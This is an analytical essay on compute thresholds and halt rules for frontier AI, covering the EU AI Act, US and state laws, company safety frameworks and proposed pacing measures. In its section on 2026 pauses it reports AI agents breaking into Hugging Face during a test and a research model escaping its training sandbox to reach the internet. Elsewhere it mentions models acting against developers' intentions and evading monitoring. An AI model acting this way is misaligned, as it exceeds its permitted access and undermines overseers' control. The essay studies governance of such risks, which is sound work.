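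The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December. Providers of all general-purpose models would have some basic duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" would have heavier duties, and the law would presume that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP posed such a risk.

The threshold gave the Parliament binding duties for the most powerful models, and it gave France and Germany a cutoff well above any model Mistral or Aleph Alpha had released. The next day, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) called the threshold too high because, as far as he knew, only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. President Macron, by contrast, complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

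### How a company can contest the presumption

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the same notice that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the heavier duties end on the day the Commission tells the developer it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a developer gains nothing by prolonging the discussion.

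The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The threshold therefore only shifts the burden of proof from officials, who must show that a model below it is exceptional, to the company, which must persuade them that a model above it is ordinary. A halt trigger would be much less automatic than it looked if companies could contest it in the same way and officials could also apply it below the threshold.

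The rules for these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) says this made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* describes the new powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office can demand documents, commission independent tests and, in extreme cases, require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores its requests risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Office prefers to start with technical talks. Ordering a withdrawal is at its discretion, and would stop the company from selling the model in Europe but not from training the next one.

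### The smaller numbers in the guidelines

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on interpreting the Act, which kept the 10²⁵ threshold but added others that also affect who has to comply. A model now usually counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The April consultation draft had suggested 10²², so the Commission raised this threshold tenfold in about three months, with far less publicity than amending the Act would have attracted.

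The guidelines also cover companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a second company trains it further with 1.5 × 10²⁵, the second company doesn't take on those duties, because it used only a quarter of the original compute, even though its own training run exceeds the Act's main threshold.

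The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said it will enforce the Act based on the guidelines, so companies have good reason to lobby over them.

### Should the threshold go up or down?

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by mid-2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned about catastrophic risks from AI, also favoured a revision.

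The Act makes the threshold fairly easy to revise. *Article 51* obliges the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Opponents need a majority to stop the Commission, as with the EU's fines for excessive deficits after 2011.

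*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission, explains that whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If regulators want to watch the most advanced models, the threshold must rise as developers use more compute. If they want to catch every model with a given level of ability, it must fall as training becomes more efficient.

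The two purposes soon require different thresholds if, each year, leading developers use about 4.5 times as much compute and the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds.

| Date | Threshold that follows the leading models | Threshold that follows a fixed ability |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| December 2024 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| December 2025 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
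| December 2026 | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,500, and the Act doesn't settle which one the Commission should follow. It defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports a higher threshold, but it also lists "algorithmic improvements" among the reasons for a change, and these support a lower one. The trade ministers in the Doha Round made a similar mistake when they bargained over a percentage without agreeing on its purpose.

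Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because the AI Office could not examine hundreds of models thoroughly. They also thought many older models above 10²⁵ FLOP probably posed no systemic risk. They suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year.

A higher threshold would thus please the companies, their governments and an overstretched regulator, and there is a respectable technical argument for it. That makes it hard to say whether raising it would erode the rule or maintain it, as with the changes to Sweden's pension brake. One sign of maintenance would be if the Commission also began designating dangerous models below the new threshold. If it only raised the number, I'd be inclined to call that erosion.

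In February 2026 the Commission made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This seems backwards, since it is difficult to review a proxy without deciding what it stands for.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still had not committed to a new compute threshold, although governments and experts had urged it to. Because a change would have to allow three months for objections, the old threshold almost certainly still applied when enforcement began in August. Officials may hesitate to change a number even when they can do so easily, because any change shows that they chose it.

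### From four models to more than thirty

According to Hacker, the threshold covered between one and four models in December 2023. The European Commission later wrote that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk, and that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros.

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train AI models, had found more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. One was Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵. Mistral, France's best-known AI company, had been comfortably below the threshold when France accepted the deal. If that estimate is right, the company crossed it less than eight months later. Unsurprisingly, France wanted a higher threshold by the following summer.

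Figures for 2026 are less reliable. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* attributes a count of more than 30 models to Epoch AI, but the same website gave a figure of 12 a month earlier. Twelve can't be a full count if Epoch had already found more than 30 the year before. Bertuzzi wrote in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months.

Forecasts varied even more. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ran from 25 to 2,007. A small team could just about examine 25 models, but 2,007 would require a large agency. When legislators vote for a fixed threshold, therefore, nobody can predict within a factor of ten how much work it will create for the regulator or how many companies it will anger.

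A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models more stable. Erben and colleagues suggest it could be set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected a threshold of this kind to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. They expected a total of 103 to 306 models to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2028.

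A relative threshold works for reporting duties but would be useless for a halt. If the largest run so far took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of that would be 5 × 10²⁵. Once somebody trained a model with ten times as much compute, the threshold would also rise tenfold. A halt trigger must stay fixed while companies approach it, so it can't have the automatic adjustment that makes a relative threshold comfortable for regulators.

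### What a FLOP count misses

The strongest technical complaint about both thresholds is that training compute predicts a model's abilities less well than it used to. The EU's presumption didn't cover DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with less than half the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it did cover Mistral Large 2, which is weaker at tasks such as mathematics.

Efficient training explains part of this. Erben and colleagues also point to "test-time compute", which developers began to use heavily with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. A model of this kind works through a problem at length before answering, and often does better the longer it works. This computation happens when somebody uses the finished model, so it doesn't count towards a training threshold.

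A model can use far more compute on one answer than on another. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and producing one token takes about two operations for each active parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 10¹⁴ operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 10¹⁶, a hundred times as many. Its training compute and legal status are the same in both cases.

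Developers can also improve a model after the main training run with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues warn that companies might keep refining an old base model, so that its abilities grow while its total compute hardly changes. Something like this may have happened already. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused more on the later stages of training.

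Developers can also get around the count by training a small model on text written by a large one. The small model benefits from the compute used for the large one, and officials have to decide how much of that compute to add to the small model's total. Erben and colleagues would count all compute that directly contributes to the finished model unless a rule excludes it. They admit that every definition gives developers a reason to design around it.

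Even an honest count is approximate. For most language models, a regulator can estimate the total with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. The regulator could instead multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reached and the length of the run. About 16,000 H100s, each running for 70 days at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

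These figures agree well, but when developers publish fewer details, the two methods can differ by as much as a factor of two. One could put a model at 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, and the other at 1.6 × 10²⁵, above it. Under the Act, the developer would probably notify the Commission to be safe, but if crossing the threshold triggered a halt, the count would become as contentious as Canada's pension forecast.

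Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of this. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends training compute as the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, on much the same grounds as MIRI. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* objects that compute is a poor measure of capability, which is itself a poor measure of risk. Cohere develops AI models and would prefer fewer rules, but the objection is sound, though limited.

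The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different uses in mind. If a filter wrongly selects a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and can then explain why the model is harmless. If the same filter triggered a halt, the developer would lose a training run worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. The filter would also miss a dangerous model below the threshold. So the evidence that compute is good enough for reporting duties doesn't show that it is good enough for a halt.

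### The American number that caught nobody

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including safety test results. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data, which might help someone design a pathogen. Both figures were placeholders until the department worked out better ones.

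No known model exceeded the White House's threshold of 10²⁶ at the time. Epoch AI put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the next generation would have needed about five times as much compute to cross the threshold. The EU's negotiators had set theirs lower, at a level that only some of the leading models exceeded. The White House's order still had some effect because companies had to report their plans as well as their finished models, but nobody had to stop or change anything.

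The Republican Party promised in July 2024 to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Four weeks later, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which was probably the first finished model above the former federal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The same thing happened to a second federal rule. In its last week, the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, again with a threshold of 10²⁶. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. In both cases, the critics spent little time on whether 10²⁶ was the right number, because they disliked the regulation itself and had the power to remove it entirely.

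The US threshold was easy to remove because it was in an executive order, which a later president can revoke with a signature. As with Helmut Kohl's pension formula, one party had made the rule alone and the other removed it after an election. A threshold in a statute would have lasted longer, since Congress would have had to vote to repeal it.

### California's veto

SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An early version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. This clause would have tightened the rule automatically as training became more efficient, but it left smaller developers unsure whether the bill applied to them. Wiener removed it and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

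The new condition reassured start-ups, but it would have loosened the rule over time instead of tightening it. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed needs about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs $139 million and the bill applies, but if the price falls to $1.40, the run costs $97 million and the bill no longer covers the model.

SB 1047 would have required much more than reports. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and be able to turn off the models they controlled, and the state attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

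Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its use of model size as a test. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that "[s]maller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and argued that a law about large models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system.

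If Newsom was worried about dangerous small models, the obvious remedy was a lower threshold or an additional test of what a model could do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz didn't believe him, and argued in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill covering more models.

### The same number, signed a year later

Newsom's next decision supports Mowshowitz's view. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the vetoed bill, and has no separate rule for small but dangerous models. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties.

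The consequence of crossing the threshold had changed. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut their models down. In fairness to Newsom, a false sense of security matters less when a law mostly requires publication, and his complaint about strict standards for basic functions no longer applied. But the size test alone can't have made SB 1047 unacceptable to him.

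New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill set a threshold that combined 10²⁶ operations with a cost of $100 million, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's but kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

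The ban on release was the part of the RAISE Act that most resembled a halt. It wasn't an automatic trigger, because it would have left the judgment first to developers and then to the courts. It still went further than the governor would accept, even though it could have applied to very few companies in the world.

SB 53 also has a cautious procedure for updating its threshold. From 2027, California's technology department must review the definitions each year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The EU's threshold is formally easier to amend, but it has so far drawn much louder opposition. This suggests that how strongly a threshold is contested depends less on how hard it is to change than on how many influential companies it burdens.

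In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast about ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If the forecast is roughly right, the American threshold will eventually cover as many models as the European one did when France and Germany asked for a change. California's revenue condition will protect smaller companies from the heavier duties, so the state may avoid a dispute like Europe's for longer.

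### Washington acts without a threshold

The federal government did not return to the 10²⁶ compute threshold in 2026. The size of a training run played no part in the White House's brief ban on two Anthropic models in June, and the three regulatory proposals before Congress in December rely mainly on officials' discretion.

The state laws also faced a federal threat that again had little to do with their compute thresholds. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A company that dislikes SB 53 can therefore hope that a federal law or court ruling will remove it entirely, and doesn't need to spend money contesting its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

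### When does the number become the dispute?

| Rule | Threshold | Who was above it at first | What opponents attacked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2023 | 10²⁵ | One to four models | Binding rules, then the number | Number under review in 2026 |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | No known model | The whole order | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ and $100 million | No known model | Liability, shutdown and the size test | Vetoed |
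| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | A few large companies | State regulation in general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ | A few large companies | The ban on release | Signed with weaker duties |

Opponents attacked whatever was easiest to remove or change. A new president could cancel the US executive order, so nobody needed to argue about its threshold. In California and New York, companies used the governor's power to refuse to sign the bills to get the costly duties removed. In Europe, the dispute centered on the threshold because the Commission could change it alone, while repealing a law that 27 governments and the Parliament had agreed on would have taken years.

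Timing also mattered, because politicians agreed on 10²⁶ without much trouble while no existing model reached it, and on 10²⁵ while it spared the European companies that had complained. A halt trigger might pass in the same way if no company could yet reach its threshold. Trouble would start when a company with a friendly government got close. Under a halt, that company would stand to lose a whole training run, whereas Mistral only had to assess risks and file reports.

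## What became of the halt rules AI companies wrote for themselves?

AI companies have also written their own stopping rules, which they can change without asking a parliament or the European Commission. Starting in 2023, several promised to halt development of a model under stated conditions. No law backed these promises at first, so they are a fairly good test of whether an organisation can bind itself when only its reputation is at stake.

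### If a model can do this, then we stop

The promises usually take an "if-then" form. A developer names a dangerous capability and the safeguards a model with it would need. If a model reaches the capability before the safeguards exist, the developer promises to stop until they do. Anthropic, for example, required stronger protection against misuse and theft of model weights for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a biological weapon.

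Unlike a compute threshold, an if-then rule lets a company avoid the halt by finishing the safeguards in time, which gives it a reason to work on them. But like any capability test, the rule takes more judgment to apply than a FLOP count.

METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this general kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight included conditions for halting development, and nine included conditions for withholding a release.

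### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own precautions, and committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its progress was too fast for it to put those precautions in place. The rules could be loosened substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was heading for catastrophe.

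Anthropic later softened the rule in stages. In 2024 it added a note that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then add little to the danger. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its third safety level, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. In the 2025 text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the halt had also become a last resort. The chief executive and another officer could first approve interim measures, and the company would pause training only if these failed.

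In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the capability threshold, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards that threshold required. Because those were ready, the company didn't have to pause.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The new version separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't have helped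 anyone.

Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told the magazine the change showed that methods of assessing and reducing risk were falling behind what the models could do. He worried that without a sharp threshold, danger could build up with no single moment to set off an alarm. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement describing Anthropic as "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

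The company's main reason is respectable. In the earlier example, stopping alone hurt the country because a rival carried on, and Anthropic has several rivals. But it knew in 2023 that it would have rivals. A promise to pause was always going to matter most when stopping meant losing ground, and Anthropic withdrew it when that situation seemed close. This fits the problem of time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

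Amodei still gives a condition for stopping. In November 2026 he wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can't check this condition as they could have checked for a missing safeguard in 2023, because it now depends on what the company believes.

### When a rival doesn't comply

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had built similar allowances into their frameworks before Anthropic dropped its pledge. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

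DeepMind's clause can apply even if no rival has misbehaved. Its framework gives examples of when a model's risk is acceptable, including when the model's security measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar capabilities. DeepMind could rely on this without announcing it.

OpenAI's version is therefore the better commitment device, since a named executive has to approve the change. Both versions have the same weakness if every company adopts them. Suppose three companies all protect their weights to a high standard and one lets its standard slip. The second can then cite the first to justify lowering its own standard, and the third can cite both, although none of them has broken its own rule. France and Germany similarly excused each other's deficits, but they had to do so by a vote with the Dutch present, and the companies would not.

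### "May consider"

SaferAI, a French non-profit, produced the most thorough review of the twelve frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps such as pausing development. It was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and a promise to stop when risk becomes unacceptable leaves a company nearly all of its discretion.

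Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Companies didn't always publish a list of changes, so outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment. Sweden's pension brake had the same problem, although its amendments went through parliament.

The low scores are partly understandable, because nuclear operators have had decades to develop their procedures and AI developers began in 2023. The assessment also covers only what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. Still, a framework that combined companies' best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the vague language was partly a choice.

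The law may now encourage companies to word their halt rules vaguely. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework. A violation is clearer when the framework commits the company to stopping at a precise threshold than when it says the company may consider stopping. The fine is small compared with the cost of a training run that exceeds $100 million, but a lawyer would presumably still advise the vaguer wording.

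A few companies set numerical thresholds. xAI accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lies less than half the time on a standard honesty test. The second figure suggests that numerical thresholds aren't necessarily demanding. Both thresholds apply to release, so exceeding them wouldn't stop training.

### The halts that did happen

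OpenAI halted some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", so it probably contributed to the August pause.

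In the second, broader halt, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes this as an agent escaping its training sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training has run without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which a person or a procedure still has to give.

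OpenAI made both decisions itself. Its 2025 framework leaves final decisions about risk to the chief executive or someone he designates, so Sam Altman or a delegate presumably approved them. Neither halt is known to have been triggered by a threshold written in advance. Under the framework, OpenAI stops developing a model that reaches a "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the alarm was about a model's behavior, and a model can escape from a badly built sandbox without reaching that level of capability.

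Anthropic slowed down as well, though no incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed the run by at least six weeks from November to improve its security and the alignment of its models. It also moved more than 100 technical employees onto projects such as alignment. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Here too, the company's leaders used their judgment to decide when to stop, and they will use it to decide when to resume.

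These executives claimed credit for the pauses rather than attributing them to a formula. Amodei announced his company's delay in an essay, and Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused "at a real competitive cost". A pause of twelve days or six weeks sets a company back little enough that its executives can benefit from claiming credit, particularly if the company has a reputation for recklessness. For longer pauses, both companies have asked for rules that would also bind their competitors.

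### A limit on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's candidate for a shared measure is perplexity. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, and perplexity measures how badly it does on text it hasn't seen. The published scores use the logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token), over N tokens

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while more recent models score below 0.8.

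Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He expected new transformative capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7 but didn't propose that range as the limit. Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea eight days later. As Constantin points out, they didn't name a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty.

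Even so, OpenAI's proposal improves on many halt plans by tying the end of the halt to a research result. Unlike MIRI's draft, it leaves open when a halt would begin and starts to describe how it would end.

Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies whose models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 455. If the first divides the page into 500 tokens and the second into 650, the first scores 0.91 per token and the second scores 0.70, which makes the second look far more advanced. Measuring per character would solve this, but negotiators would still have to agree on which text to use.

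Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December and published the company's own scores. He welcomed the idea but described three drawbacks of a limit based on pre-training loss, which is essentially the same as log-perplexity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that such a limit ignores reinforcement learning. A report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 is less capable than o3, at 137 against 149, but has a lower loss, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

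His second objection was that developers could easily cheat by adjusting training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as able. A halt trigger would give companies a reason to want a bad score, unlike most tests. His third objection was that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic had found evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

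Anthropic has an interest in this argument too, because a limit on loss alone might soon apply to it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the loss of an unreleased Anthropic model from November fell sharply. According to the same report, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in many cases far less, even though some of them advanced the frontier. A halt trigger set at the American reporting threshold would not have stopped those models.

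### Waiting before the next model

Amodei has proposed requiring a company that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. He wants this to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds the next without human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment.

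This comes close to an automatic trigger for one kind of AI development. The halt starts when the model is finished and ends at a preset time, so nobody has to take responsibility for restarting. The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is the weak point, because a company could improve its models in small steps and argue that no single step was significant.

The wait would also delay research by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 1.3 times as fast as the last. In 60 days the old model does what the new one would have done in 46, so the company loses 14 days, or about 83 over six generations. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 30 days per generation, or 180 over six. The rule slows companies most when their models are improving fastest, which is presumably when a government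 would want it to.

More detailed modelling gives results of the same order. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland put the effect of Anthropic's six-week postponement at only two or three days because the company's other research carries on, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Both calculations use the same model of AI progress, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so they don't confirm each other.

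The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was more critical. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

### Compute shares, old models and a risk budget

Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which had published a longer menu in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offered the US government four options, roughly in order of difficulty:

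1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on running models for customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute, perhaps 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research.
3. A cap on the models that companies may use to automate AI research. They might have to use models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
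4. A maximum level of risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which independent assessors would judge.

The second option would leave 5% of a company's compute for everything else, including training the next model. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so they would gain little by hiding commercial work there. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, which is notoriously hard to define. But a fixed share allows more computing as a company grows. If its computing power quadruples in a year, 5% of the new total equals 20% of the old one. Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares, so this formula would need regular revision too.

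The fourth option targets the danger directly, but its limit is looser than it looks. A 1% risk each month adds up to about 11% over a year, or about 30% if three companies each run that risk independently. The group called this approach its best guess at the ideal regime if governments could carry it out well, but admitted that the assessments would be subjective. By December it thought pacing AI through such safety assessments was the wrong approach for now, and preferred limits on the compute that companies devote to AI research. Its members would rather have an immediate pause, followed by an attempt at a deal with China, than any of these options.

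### Whom each measure would hurt

The measure a rule uses would matter to the companies at least as much as the number it sets. The entries below are inferences from how each rule would work.

| Measure | Would probably burden most | Would probably favour |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Companies whose gains come from better pre-training | Companies that rely on reinforcement learning |
| Training compute | Companies that depend on very large runs | Efficient developers, apparently including Anthropic |
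| Waiting period, or a cap on newer models | Companies whose latest model does much of their research | Companies that automate little research or improve in small steps |
| Compute shares | Research start-ups with few customers | Companies with popular products |
| Risk limit | Companies without staff to prepare safety arguments | Companies that are good at persuading assessors |

Any fixed limit on capability or training would also help companies that are behind. OpenAI and Anthropic each had the scientific reasons they gave for their measures, so it would be unfair to conclude that they chose them for competitive advantage. But each company can use its unpublished results to work out where a proposed limit would fall, while a government official in the same discussions would mostly have to rely on what the companies say.

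Kaplan's remedy is to track three measures alongside pre-training loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Four measures would be harder for a company to manipulate than one. But they will sometimes conflict, as loss and ability did for GPT-4.5 and o3, and somebody would then have to decide whether to stop training.

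## Who should be able to override or suspend a halt?

An automatic trigger can wrongly stop a training run if two measures give conflicting results for a model or an inspector counts the same operations twice. If nobody can correct the mistake, the company loses the run needlessly, and governments that foresee such mistakes may refuse to sign up to the rule. But if a minister can cancel the halt, everyone who is losing money will ask her to do so. Each day she declines, the halt looks more like her own decision, so the trigger protects her less from blame.

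Treaty drafters often face this problem when they write clauses that let a state adjust or leave its commitments. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares these clauses to insurance policies because they make governments more willing to sign. Clauses that are too easy to use invite opportunism, while clauses that are too hard to use can deter governments from signing or lead them to break the rules when compliance becomes burdensome. Without such clauses, governments can still interpret vague terms to suit themselves or stop complying without announcing it. A government with no formal way to override an AI halt might classify a favoured company's training run as two smaller ones to avoid triggering the halt.

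### Who decides, and on what evidence?

A company might claim that the inspectors miscounted its operations. Other technicians could check that from the chip logs without involving politicians. The company might instead accept the count but argue that the model is safe, which calls for expert judgment. Or a government might argue that it needs the model despite the danger, perhaps to respond to a pandemic or to a rival that has cheated, and only politicians can weigh that claim. If one official hears all these arguments, a company with weak safety evidence can present its request as a matter of national security. It would be safer to send each kind of claim to a different body and make the company choose its grounds at the start.

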